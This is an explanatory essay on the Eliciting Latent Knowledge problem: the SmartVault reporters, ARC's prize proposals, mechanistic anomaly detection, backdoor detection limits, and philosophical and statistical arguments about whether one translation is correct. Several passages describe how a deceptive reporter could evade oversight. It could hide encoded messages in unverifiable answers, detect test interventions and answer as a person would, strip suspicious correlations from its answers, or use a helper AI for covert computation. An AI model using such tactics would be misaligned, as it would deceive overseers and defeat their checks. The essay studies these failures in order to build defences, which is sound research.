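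A related penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The human simulator needs the forecast video, which is computed last, while the direct translator can work from an earlier variable. The reporter would choose which activations to read, and the penalty would count all the computation that went into them. It would also count the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and repeat the predictor's work without penalty.

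Suppose the predictor simulates events minute by minute. A thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond in minute 5, and the screen rips in minute 50. The translator needs only the first five minutes of the simulation to answer that the diamond is gone. The simulator has to wait for minute 50, because the simulation doesn't show until then whether a person watching the video will notice the theft.

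Unfortunately, it can also be certain what a person will believe before it is certain what is true. A very competent thief might disable the camera in minute 2 so that it always shows the diamond, then take the diamond in minute 5 only if nobody can detect the theft. By minute 2 it is certain that a person will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will stay or a person will believe that it stays. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favors reporters that use it, and they will miss the theft. A larger predictor makes the problem worse, because each further variable takes more computation to infer and a search for shortcuts is more likely to save time overall.

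### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A direct translator is specific to one predictor's internal representation. It might detect a diamond by testing whether node 38 equals node 187, which gives nonsense for a predictor in which those nodes mean something else. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter works with.

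Nobody can count all those predictors, so an appendix estimates the penalty by a search. Let P be the complexity of the real predictor, A the complexity of the simplest alternative predictor whose forecasts make the reporter's answers look plausible, and C the complexity of the reporter. The penalty is

R = C + (P − A)

A translator contains a lot of information about its predictor, so any alternative predictor that works with the translator must be nearly as complex as the original. This makes P − A small. A much simpler alternative may work with a simulator.

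Suppose P is 5,000,000 bits, the translator is 2,000,000 bits, and the simulator is 1,000,000 bits. If the simplest alternatives are 4,500,000 bits for the translator and 1,500,000 bits for the simulator, the penalty is 2,500,000 for the translator and 4,500,000 for the simulator. The translator gets the lower penalty even though it is twice as complex, because part of its length also describes the predictor.

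A bad reporter can include a description of the real predictor and run a quick check against it before answering. If the predictor is different, the reporter gives nonsense. Otherwise it simulates a person. It then works with only one predictor, and the only extra bits it needs are those that store the description. That is a lot if the description is 5,000,000 bits long. But a predictor can have a huge number of variables and still be simple to describe, as with a physical simulation in which every atom obeys the same few laws. If P is only 10,000 bits, then P − A is at most 10,000 bits for either reporter, which can't make up for a 1,000,000-bit difference in C.

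The escape is not entirely convincing, because a predictor of the real world also has to specify the world's initial state. It needs to represent that rooms often contain people, for example, which requires a lot of information about people. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would make the penalty work but said the question wasn't completely settled.

### Consistency across cases

A human simulator treats each case separately and gives whatever answer a person would find convincing, so comparing its answers across cases might expose it. For example, it is suspicious if two plans and their videos are nearly identical but the reporter mentions tampering only in the case where a person could see it.

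In a subtler example from the report, repeatedly reading one location in memory looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. When this happens, the predictor gives a 49 per cent chance that somebody has tampered with the camera and a 1 per cent chance that the vault has stopped the thief, so the video will show a diamond about half the time. A person who notices the memory access but doesn't understand it gives each explanation a probability of only 1 per cent.

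The simulator combines the predictor's forecast of the video with the person's reasoning. In the half of cases where the video shows a diamond, the person thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, so the simulator gives each a probability of about 25 per cent. It gives them less than a 1 per cent chance of occurring together, because either one explains the video without the other. If they were independent, that chance would be about 6 per cent (0.25 × 0.25). The direct translator gives tampering 49 per cent, a successful defence 1 per cent and both together about 0.5 per cent, as independence implies. A penalty on the simulator's strange negative correlation would therefore favour the translator.

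A bad reporter could get around this by detecting such correlations in its own answers and adjusting the answers to remove them. It would have to identify where the person's expectations are wrong, which seems to require many runs of the predictor, but runs of an intermediate-sized model might be enough. If the human net has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. A thousand runs of the intermediate model would then take roughly 2,000 × N computation, while a translator that used only one in a million of the predictor's variables would still use a million × N of them.

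Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists. Otherwise, consistency checks alone would determine the truth, whereas in practice people also use preferences such as simplicity to choose among consistent stories. But they call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might well give direct translation a large advantage. A bad reporter has to answer each case without information about which other cases its answers must match, and the number of possible combinations is exponentially large. Honest answers could therefore be the easiest way to stay consistent.

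Their practical advice was to train many reporters with different penalties and different data, and to reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. One direct translator among them would then be enough to catch it. This stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another, because disagreement would no longer be evidence of a hidden theft.

### The 2022 prize proposals

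The Alignment Research Center ran its contest in January and February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Prizes went to proposals that overcame the counterexamples already on the list, whether or not the organizers thought they would work.

One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. When a safe diamond and a stolen one produce identical videos, only the direct translator's answers differ, so rewarding sensitivity to the predictor's state should favour it.

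The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. It works out which events a person would consider possible after watching the video, uses the digits of the state to pick one at random, and answers as if that event had happened. If a person would give a 5 per cent chance that the diamond is gone, this reporter will answer "gone" about one time in twenty, whether or not the diamond was stolen. In training, where people are confident of the answer, the random choice nearly always agrees with the label. The reporter's answers depend on the predictor's state but contain no more information about the diamond than the simulator's answers do.

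Some prizewinners tried to exclude this by rewarding only useful information. A second AI, with limited computing power, would use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Randomly chosen answers would be hard to use, but a reporter could encode a message in the wording of its answers. If developers allow only short answers and check that they are consistent, the reporter can still hide the message in claims that nobody can verify, for instance about the far side of the moon. Developers could avoid irrelevant questions, but when a video doesn't show whether tampering occurred, the reporter can encode the message in its answer to that question.

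Other entrants proposed looking for signs that a reporter contains a model of human beliefs, for example by testing how easily another AI could adapt it to predict human behaviour. The organizers responded with a scrambled human simulator that gives the same answers but is useless for anything else. Scrambling makes the simulator more complex and slower, but it could still be simpler and faster than a direct translator if translation is very computationally demanding. The random-seed counterexample relies on the same condition. Much of the list therefore depends on the argument from size, and would no longer be convincing if translation turned out to be simple and fast in real networks.

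Under one winning proposal, which challenges that argument, developers would train a series of gradually stronger predictors and penalize only the change from each reporter to the next. In the earlier made-up example, adding 1,000 variables to the predictor adds 10,000 bits to the translator, while replacing the translator with a simulator takes 1,000,000 bits. If the first reporter is a direct translator, updating it takes fewer bits at every step than replacing it, even after the predictor has passed 100,000 variables.

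This fails if the predictor acquires a completely new way of making forecasts. For example, it might first track gliders, small patterns that drift across the Game of Life, and later begin tracking individual cells too. The predictor could still change smoothly, because the new method's influence on the forecast could grow gradually from very little. But the translator for the new method would have to appear all at once. If it took 2,000,000 bits, adding a human simulator for that part would take fewer bits, and the reporter would then translate part of the predictor's computation and simulate a person for the rest. This counterexample seems weaker than the others, since it requires both a sudden new method and a long translator for it.

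Another idea was to require small changes in the world to produce small changes in the answers. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might raise a fake screen faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator would answer almost identically about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator would switch from "gone" to "safe". But developers would have to measure changes in the world by changes in the predictor's state, and the sizes of these changes may not correspond. If the predictor stores information as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes what that state represents.

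A different kind of proposal would make the predictor depend on honest translation. The predictor would stop halfway through its forecast, and the reporter would translate its state into the human net. A second AI would do inference in that net and return the result for the predictor to finish the forecast. A direct translator could save the predictor work, but a human simulator would not help, because the predictor would already have done the second AI's inference in order to simulate the person.

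However, the predictor could also use the second AI as a source of computing power. The reporter might describe an imaginary room with a computer running a calculation that the predictor needs. To forecast what happens in the room, the second AI would have to carry out the calculation. The result would help the predictor a great deal, even though the description had almost nothing to do with the real vault.

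One winner proposed testing the reporter by intervention. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later part of the computation, and check whether the other answers still make sense. A bad reporter could monitor one part of the state and, if it detected interference there, answer as a person would in the imagined situation. Triggering this response could take a much smaller change than realistically altering the predictor's picture of the vault, so the test would select that smaller change. To rule this out, developers would need to know in advance which changes to the state correspond to real changes in the world, which is much of what they were trying to find out.

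### From the right answers to the right reasons

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about their vaguest approach, which might tell the two reporters apart by tracing why their answers fit human expectations. For example, a person expects a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven, and both reporters would give answers that fit this expectation. The translator's answers fit because the predictor's own variables are related in this way, while the simulator's fit because it searches for a story that a person would find plausible.

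The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) turned this idea into a plan that needs no reporter. Researchers start with many cases in which the video shows a diamond because the diamond really is there, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces this pattern. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new case, they ask whether the same explanation applies. Let f(x) measure how strongly the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the normal cases. For a new input x*, they ask how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the usual mechanisms account for.

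Suppose the usual explanation for the picture is that the camera records light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the arrangement changes even though the picture stays the same. Even an atom-by-atom replica would be an anomaly, because the atoms normally stay in place by resisting small disturbances, whereas here someone has made a very large disturbance and arranged for it to leave no trace.

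The same post proposes a test in the Game of Life, on a 100-by-100 grid with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In every training case where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing, so the single-glider explanation would no longer apply. Researchers could therefore pick out "the same glider" by its role in producing the correlation, without defining it in terms of cells. In another post, the Alignment Research Center used gliders as a simple demonstration of the general approach.

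This version requires only one distinction, between the usual cause of a reassuring video and all other causes, so the effort of translating every human concept no longer matters. But it replaces the problem of choosing among rival mappings with a similar one, choosing among rival explanations. An explanation that is too narrow will make an honest defence against an unfamiliar burglary tool look like an anomaly, while one that is too broad may cover tampering as well. For example, "The system does whatever makes the video look good" would be true of every normal case and of every hidden theft. Data from normal cases alone can't settle how broad the explanation should be.

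The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three tasks: defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether an explanation applies to a particular case. It identifies the second task as the most likely to fail, because there is no simple reason to expect it to be tractable.

Checking could also be intractable. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers the possibility that two clearly different mechanisms produce the same behaviour and no efficient method can tell them apart. Fermat's test for prime numbers illustrates the difficulty. It checks whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, for a number a that shares no factor with n. Every prime n passes for every such a, but so does 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17.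 Other efficient tests identify 561 as composite, but nothing guarantees that an efficient test exists for every pair of mechanisms.

In 2025 Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave on particular inputs. A defender sees an input and must decide whether it triggers the backdoor. The defender can do this efficiently if the model is drawn from a class of functions that is efficiently learnable from examples. No efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of reasonable size, provided that a form of cryptographic scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. The theorem concerns the worst case over all such programs, and networks produced by ordinary training may be much easier to defend. Still, it suggests that a general method would have to exploit something about how the network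 was produced.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* draws a similar lesson. It proposes watching the network during training and recording new structure as it forms, because cryptography suggests that recovering everything from the finished network could be infeasible. ARC has also changed its immediate goal and now works mainly on estimating a network's behavior from its weights, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble the ones already tested. For one simple type of network with random weights, it has a method that estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs.

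The purpose is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains why ordinary testing isn't enough. A model smarter than the system checking its outputs could fool it. Even a perfect checker would need an impractical number of samples if catastrophes are rare, such as about a billion to see one failure that occurs once in a billion inputs.

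Distinguishing the reasons behind an answer is now an optional part of this agenda. According to the *Mike's-Eye View*, the work is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has managed to state the hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano, who returned to lead the organization in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he still expects explanations to help developers define training goals by the causes of what they observe. He has spent little time on this recently because finding any explanations at all is probably the harder problem.

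The post describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second, riskier bet is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he thinks the chance of this is below one half. He gives the organization about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he expects a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

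## Philosophical argument: is there one correct translation?

Developers who penalize a reporter in training hope to find the correct mapping among the many that fit the labels. They assume that one of these mappings is correct. Philosophers had already questioned a similar assumption about languages. Some argued that even complete evidence about how people use their words would not determine what the words refer to.

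### Quine's rabbits

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine described a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and records whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither. The linguist also has to guess which sounds mean yes and no, for example by repeating the speaker's own remarks and noting which response usually follows.

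Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as two sets of stimulations, those that would prompt a speaker to agree with the sentence and those that would prompt the speaker to disagree. He used stimulations, such as patterns of light on the eye, rather than actual rabbits, because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same agreement as a real one. The labels in the SmartVault would likewise be the same for a real object and a convincing fake.

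"Gavagai" may have the same stimulus meaning as "rabbit", but also as "undetached rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" (a brief slice of a rabbit's life), since both are present whenever a rabbit is. The speaker's agreement therefore can't distinguish between these translations. In a passage reproduced in *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, Quine remarks that the linguist simply takes the speaker to be "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts.

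The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether they are the same gavagai. A "yes" seems to rule out "rabbit part" as the translation, since an ear isn't a foot. But to ask the question, the linguist must already have translated the speaker's word for "same". If that word means "part of the same rabbit as", the answer is "yes" even if "gavagai" means "rabbit part". Quine claimed more generally that adjustments like this can offset one another throughout a language. Two translation manuals could then fit everything speakers would ever say and still give different meanings for many sentences. The manuals have little room to differ on sentences tied directly to sensory stimulation, such as "the screen is bright", and much more on sentences about hidden machinery.

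Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, names Evans and Fodor among the philosophers who offered counterexamples to Quine, and Wright among those who suggested repairs. Colour words illustrate such a dispute. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", we might expect a speaker who sees a brown rabbit with one white foot to agree that a white gavagai is present. A defender of the odd translation can reply that the speaker's word for "white" means "part of a white rabbit", but each such repair makes the translation longer. Statistical work on natural latents is a different attempt to answer Quine, and gives conditions under which two models must share a concept.

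Researchers who study a predictor have much more evidence than Quine's linguist. Quine deliberately ignored what happens inside the speaker's head, because he was interested in the language that speakers share and not in how any individual's brain works. Researchers can read every activation and run the network on any input. But an activation that is high exactly when a rabbit is present is also high exactly when undetached rabbit parts are present, so more measurements of this kind won't show which of the two it represents. How the network uses the activation might give some evidence. For example, a network that stores the number 1 when it sees one rabbit is probably not counting parts, although one could reinterpret the number too.

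A similar gap between evidence and theory exists in science. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, discussed the idea that different theories could agree on all possible observations. Under this idea, called underdetermination, one of the theories could still be true even if nobody can tell which. Quine went further about translation, concluding that there is no fact of the matter about whether a word refers to rabbits, their stages or their parts.

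The two-reporter problem looks like underdetermination. The diamond is either in the room or gone, and the labels don't show which reporter will be right about it. Developers could solve this with better evidence or a well-chosen assumption. If the mapping were indeterminate in Quine's sense, there would be no single correct mapping for them to find.

### Every word changes and every sentence stays true

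Putnam (1980, *Models and Reality*) argued that evidence of this kind doesn't fix the reference of any word. In his example, an unusual interpretation makes "cat" refer to dogs and "dog" refer to cats, and changes what all the other words refer to in order to compensate.

A world of three objects is enough to see how this works. Suppose it contains a diamond, a camera and a thief, and the camera is filming the diamond. The language has three nouns and the verb "films", which refers to the set of pairs in which the first object films the second. Now move every referent along by one place, from the diamond to the camera, from the camera to the thief, and from the thief to the diamond:

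| Word | Usual referent | New referent |
|---|---|---|
| "diamond" | the diamond | the camera |
| "camera" | the camera | the thief |
| "thief" | the thief | the diamond |
| "films" | the pair (camera, diamond) | the pair (thief, camera) |

"A camera films a diamond" is true on the usual interpretation because the pair (camera, diamond) is in the set of pairs that "films" refers to. On the new interpretation, "camera" refers to the thief and "diamond" refers to the camera. The sentence is still true, because the pair (thief, camera) is in the new set for "films". "A thief films a diamond" is false on both interpretations, because (thief, diamond) is not in the usual set and (diamond, camera) is not in the new one.

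The same holds for every sentence in the language. Let π be the function that moves each object along by one place. For any two objects x and y:

(π(x), π(y)) is in the new set for "films" exactly when (x, y) is in the old set

This is true because π never sends two objects to the same object. "Not" and "and" only combine truth values, so they can't introduce a difference. "Something" and "everything" can't either, because π reaches every object exactly once. There are 6 ways to arrange three objects and 3,628,800 ways to arrange ten, and each gives an interpretation that preserves every truth value. Only words that apply to everything or to nothing, such as "thing", keep the same referents under every arrangement.

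Putnam began from the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in logic about the sizes of the structures that can satisfy a theory. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) points out that the argument needs only the simple fact that a theory true of one structure is also true of any exact copy.

If someone permuted all of a reporter's words in this way, it would cause no practical problem, because a person who asked whether the diamond was in the vault would still get the correct "yes" or "no". Ontology identification concerns mappings that give different answers, so a complete permutation isn't an example of the problem.

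A related but more serious problem is that, as Lewis puts it, almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. The exceptions are worlds with too few objects and theories that contradict themselves. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and left a fake on the pedestal. Someone who has watched the video believes that the diamond is on the pedestal. This belief is false, but it becomes true if we interpret "diamond" as referring to the fake. If an interpretation only has to make people's beliefs true, people can hardly ever be wrong.

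Putnam did require an interpretation to agree with everything people can observe, but the person in this example has observed nothing that conflicts with "diamond" referring to the fake. He also raised the problem for "mentalese", the hypothetical language in which a brain computes. A program for using mentalese mentions only what is inside the computer, so he doubted that the program alone could determine which external things its symbols stand for. Much the same doubt applies to a predictor's activations.

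### Causes, natural divisions and more theory

One reply is that causes connect words to things. People learned the word "diamond" through contact with diamonds, so it refers to diamonds and not to cameras. Putnam had helped to develop an account of this kind for words such as "water", but he thought it didn't help here. He described the causal reply as "just adding more theory", because stating it means adding sentences about causes to the theory. A permutation also changes what the word "causes" refers to in those sentences, and the enlarged theory is still true.

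Lewis thought Putnam's rejoinder misunderstood what a constraint is. The causal constraint requires real causal links between words and their referents, not just an interpretation that makes a theory about causes true. A sceptic can always ask how the words in the latest answer got their reference, so the other side can never win the debate, even if its account is right. Lewis also saw why the rejoinder is tempting. If reference were entirely a matter of what people stipulate, every constraint would be one more stipulation. He concluded that reference isn't entirely up to them.

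Lewis's distinction applies to machine learning. Adding more labelled answers gives the reporter more sentences to make true, and a human simulator can make those true as well. A penalty instead changes which mapping training returns, whatever the labels mean. Developers can therefore impose a constraint in the way Lewis requires, but they still have to find the right one.

Causal links alone might pick out the wrong thing. Putnam observes that the dominant cause of our beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks, although one causal theory restricts which kinds of causal chain count. The SmartVault's predictor learns about diamonds only through camera footage. A causal account would have to explain why the predictor's internal variable refers to the diamond and not to its image, since both belong to the same causal chain.

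Lewis preferred a constraint that depends on the referents themselves. Classes that follow real divisions in nature are more eligible as meanings than arbitrary collections. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. The class of grue things, which on one definition are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue, ranks lower still. For Lewis, the fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge, are the most eligible, and other properties are less eligible the longer their definitions in those terms. He held that the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between choosing eligible referents and making people's beliefs true.

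Lewis's proposal deals fairly well with the three-object world, because the new referent of "films" is a strange relation that we can define only by starting with filming and then listing the substitutions. But Lewis concedes in a note that undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. His proposal therefore works much better against Putnam's argument than against Quine's. Lewis was content to leave moderate indeterminacy.

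Eligibility resembles the complexity penalty on reporters, but it measures the length of a definition in terms of fundamental properties such as mass and charge. In those terms, "what a person would believe after watching this video" takes far longer to define than "diamond", so Lewis's measure would strongly favour the direct translator. Training can't apply this measure because it has access only to the predictor's variables, and the human simulator might be shorter in those terms. The two measures would agree if the predictor's variables followed the same natural divisions as the fundamental properties, but only experiments can show whether they do.

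PhilPapers' short guide to the debate, *The model theoretic argument*, lists further replies, such as using a stronger logic. According to the guide, much of the later literature concerns whether the "more theory" rejoinder is legitimate.

Putnam thought it was a mistake to suppose that a language could have a complete pattern of use and still lack an interpretation. As he put it, "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." On his view, people understand a sentence when they have mastered ways of verifying it, and it is then trivial that "cat" refers to cats.

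This answer works badly for the SmartVault if only the labellers' procedures count, because a perfectly hidden theft passes all of them. It works better if other procedures also count, such as opening the vault and testing the stone. But developers want a reporter because they can't carry out those procedures for every plan.

### Training as a search for an interpretation

A later critic of the ELK report applied this argument to reporters. In this version, the labelled answers are a set of sentences, and the predictor's internal state is the world they describe. Training searches for an interpretation that makes the sentences true. One interpretation connects "diamond" with the predictor's representation of diamonds, but another might connect it with the representation of eggs and still fit a small set of labels. Unlike the corrections a human translator gets from speakers of both languages,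 the corrections here all come from the human side.

More data and a penalty on complexity should remove most accidental matches, such as the one with eggs. The critic was more worried about a reporter with a general method for producing such matches. This reporter predicts what the teacher would answer, then constructs an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes the answer true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians know general procedures for building one. The reporter need not use the same interpretation for the next question.

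Suppose the predictor's state reflects a theft, but the teacher would answer that the diamond is safe. This reporter answers "safe" and supplies an interpretation that makes the answer true. It has translated the state in a formal sense, but its answer gives people no information they wouldn't get from a human simulator. Requiring answers to be true under some interpretation therefore can't rule out this reporter. According to theoretical work on neural networks, any algorithm can likewise be mapped to any network if the mappings can be arbitrarily complicated.

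The critic's argument depends on how freely a reporter can choose its interpretations. Building a new interpretation for every question takes computation and a lot of machinery, and a penalty on these could favor a reporter that uses one fixed dictionary. The counterexamples to such penalties rely on translation also needing a lot of computation or machinery, so the argument is most worrying for a very large predictor with no simple dictionary.

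The critic proposed training reporters on the judgements of experts in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the parts of a network compute. The reporters would then have to use information about the network's structure, but they would also copy the experts' systematic mistakes. The critic also suggested recording when each internal variable first appears in training. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because someone gave the planet that name in 1846 and others passed it on. Similarly, a variable's history might help identify what it represents, even when its present role fits several interpretations.

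### Questions with unambiguous answers

Christiano and colleagues avoid much of Quine's problem by setting borderline cases aside, a restriction they call narrow elicitation. The reporter only has to answer questions that people already understand and doesn't have to teach them new concepts. A reporter that meant "undetached diamond parts" by "diamond" would be acceptable, because it would give the same answer about whether the vault was empty.

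For example, suppose a predictor describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago. The reporter should answer "yes", even though nothing in the predictor's description stays the same. But the correct answer depends on why the chair looks the same. If somebody had secretly swapped it for an identical one, it would be wrong to answer that the chair had simply stood there. Replacing the chair piece by piece would make "same chair" more ambiguous, but it would still be wrong to say that the chair had simply stood there.

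Christiano and colleagues would like causes to guide the reporter's answers even when a human concept is mistaken. Suppose people blame flu on miasma, and ten guests fall ill after a party. If flu spread among them, the reporter should answer that miasma was present, because people use that word for whatever produces such outbreaks. If somebody poisoned the guests, it should answer that there was no miasma, even if the outbreak looks the same. Christiano and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy in such cases.

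Christiano and colleagues hope that narrow elicitation is enough for safety because people can leave harder questions to their future selves, provided they stay safe in the meantime. If it has become ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. But narrow elicitation leaves out some dangers. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him answer "7" when he is asked for a random number. People have no better explanation for such a choice than chance, so the reporter may call it random. If the machines instead made him answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, it would be clearly wrong to say that he learned the answer at school. A subtle change to someone's values could look more like the first case than the second, so Christiano and colleagues look for other ways to prevent manipulation.

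A question can also be ambiguous without the asker noticing. The critic who discussed interpretations gives the example of jade in 1763, before anyone knew that the word covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If the vault's machinery turned jadeite into nephrite, the answer to "Is the jade still in the vault?" would be "yes", even though the change could matter a great deal. The critic wanted reporters to add a warning when an answer depends on a distinction people haven't yet drawn. Such a warning goes beyond narrow elicitation, and it would be of little use if it appeared on nearly every answer from an advanced predictor.

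### What counts as knowing

Narrow elicitation also requires that the model know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues give seven informal signs of this. Applied to a reporter that answers "the diamond is there" after a theft, they are roughly as follows:

- The question is plainly about something in the world, both in this case and in the relevant training cases.
- "There" and "gone" are very different answers.
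- The diamond's location has observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The model understands how people talk about the subject, and it would answer correctly in cases where people could work out the truth, if training rewarded this.
- The location matters to the model's original task, so the best forecast depends on it.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the location, and this helps to explain why the model forecasts well.
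- In this particular case, and because of that same feature, the forecast fits a world where the diamond is gone much better than an alternative where it is there.

They offer these signs as strong evidence, but a model could know something without showing all of them, and human judgement remains the final test. The last sign is hard to apply to a perfect fake, because a forecast of a normal-looking video would fit a quiet night as well as it fits the theft. It would fit badly with a failed burglary that left visible damage. Whether the predictor "knew" about the theft therefore depends on which alternative one considers.

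The requirement that a feature track the diamond's location is a causal constraint of the kind Lewis defended. It rules out interpretations invented after the fact, because the feature must have contributed to the model's accuracy. It doesn't distinguish diamonds from undetached diamond parts, but narrow elicitation doesn't require that distinction. The more serious rival to a feature that tracks the diamond's location is one that tracks what people would believe, which could also help the model predict videos with people in them.

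Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling a representation in a language model a belief. It should be accurate, cohere with the model's other representations, work uniformly across subjects, and be used by the model. A representation of human opinion could do well on all four in the cases people can check. It would be wrong about a theft hidden from people, but a test of accuracy would show this only if somebody already knew about the theft.

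Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be true. One of the main challenges he sets is "thought logging", which means recording a system's relevant attitudes over time. Thought logging requires more than a list of active concepts, because a predictor might represent "the diamond is in the room" as true, or as something the guard believes. A tool that only detects the concept of a diamond in a room can't tell these apart, and the difference between the two reporters depends on this distinction.

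### A reporter that always gains one more case

A 2022 reply to the ELK report, whose discussion produced the lookup-table example, examines what a guaranteed solution to the problem would imply. It considers a yes-or-no question, a set C of cases in which the question has an objective answer, and a smaller set E of easy cases, which people can recognize and answer perfectly. A reporter is conservative if it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may make the opposite mistake. It is helpful if it answers "yes" in at least one case outside E.

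Under this definition, an automated ontology identifier always finds a reporter with both properties using only labels in E. To keep the task fair, the predictor must do some useful computation, meaning that a suitable reporter exists and is simple to compute from the predictor's internal values.

Let B₀ be the easy cases whose answer is "yes", and let B₁ be the cases where the new reporter answers "yes". Neither set contains a wrong "yes", so their union doesn't either:

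B₀ ∪ B₁ contains only cases where the truth is "yes"

Because the reporter is helpful, the union includes at least one case that people couldn't label before. Developers can add the new cases to the easy set, train another predictor if necessary, and repeat. The process can stop only when there is no true "yes" left to find, and the combined system then answers every case in C correctly.

In the earlier example of 100 new plans, the diamond really stays in place under 60 of them. Each round finds at least one of these plans, so after at most 60 rounds the system has found all 60 and can answer "no" to the other 40. Developers have then built an oracle from a narrow set of easy labels, provided that they can always find another predictor that does useful computation. The reply doesn't establish that they can, or that the process would reach its endpoint when C is infinite.

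The argument also depends heavily on perfect safety. If each round had an independent 1 per cent chance of adding a wrong "yes", the chance of 60 rounds without a mistake would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent. Any mistake would become a training label for later rounds. The reply suggests that a weaker guarantee might allow much the same iteration, but doesn't prove it.

Its main concern is where the oracle's knowledge would come from. People extend their concepts to new situations partly according to their purposes. For example, an experienced pilot from another country arrived without a local licence at a paragliding event that separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. The organizers could reasonably have classified the pilot in several ways, and chose one that suited their aims. A reporter that extended every concept correctly would apparently need to know such aims, but its training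 labels would contain only answers to factual questions.

In the discussion of the reply, its author gave a sharper example. A robotic surgeon turns a dog into an exact mirror image of itself. Its organs look normal, but its molecules now have the opposite handedness from those in any food on Earth, so the dog will starve. A reporter that answers "yes" to "Is the dog healthy?" has extended the concept of health too far. If the surgeon did the same to a diamond, nobody would mind, and the diamond would still be in the vault. Moving or rotating either is harmless. The author doubted that a reporter could know that mirroring matters for the dog and not for the diamond without knowing what people value about each.

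One commenter objected that a true answer need not exist for every case. A reporter could answer the easy cases and some clear but difficult ones, and output "ambiguous" for everything else. The planner would then choose only plans with a clear "yes", and nobody would need to decide whether a diamond taken apart and reassembled molecule by molecule is still the same diamond.

Another commenter thought the meaning of C changed during the argument without acknowledgment. At first C contained only cases with objective answers, but the worry about values concerns cases where the question has become unclear. If C includes those cases, the assumption that helpful and conservative reporters always exist is much stronger, and its strange consequences are unsurprising.

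According to the reply, a reporter would also need to understand people's values to determine when to stop. This seems too strong if the reporter can stop early. It could treat any mirror-image object as unfamiliar and decline to answer about both the dog and the diamond. That would lose some useful answers about diamonds but wouldn't require a theory of what people want from dogs. The dog example is harder to dismiss when the reporter must also be useful, since a reporter that declines every unfamiliar case will reject many good plans. Even then, a person could ask whether the dog will be able to eat, and that question has a clear answer.

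The reply was an attempt to prove that an automated ontology identifier is impossible. It derives consequences that seem unreasonable, but no formal contradiction. A proof would have ruled out only an automatic method that works from a limited set of easy cases and guarantees both safety and generalization. People could still study a predictor piece by piece and work out for themselves which of its computations correspond to their concepts.

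## Statistical theory: when data determine hidden variables

Whether labelled cases can single out one mapping is a question of identifiability, which statisticians study separately from training. They assume that an unknown process generates the data from hidden variables, and ask whether unlimited data would reveal those variables.

### Models that no observation can separate

Write a model as a pair M = (Q, K). Q is the probability distribution of the latent variables, and K gives the probability of each observation for each value of those variables. Together they determine P(M), the distribution of the observations. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, call a class of models identifiable up to a relation ~ if, for any two models M and M′ in the class:

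P(M) = P(M′) implies M ~ M′

The relation ~ specifies which differences between models to ignore, such as the order of the latent variables or the units in which one of them is measured. Whether a model is identifiable therefore depends on the choice of ~ and on which alternative models one allows.

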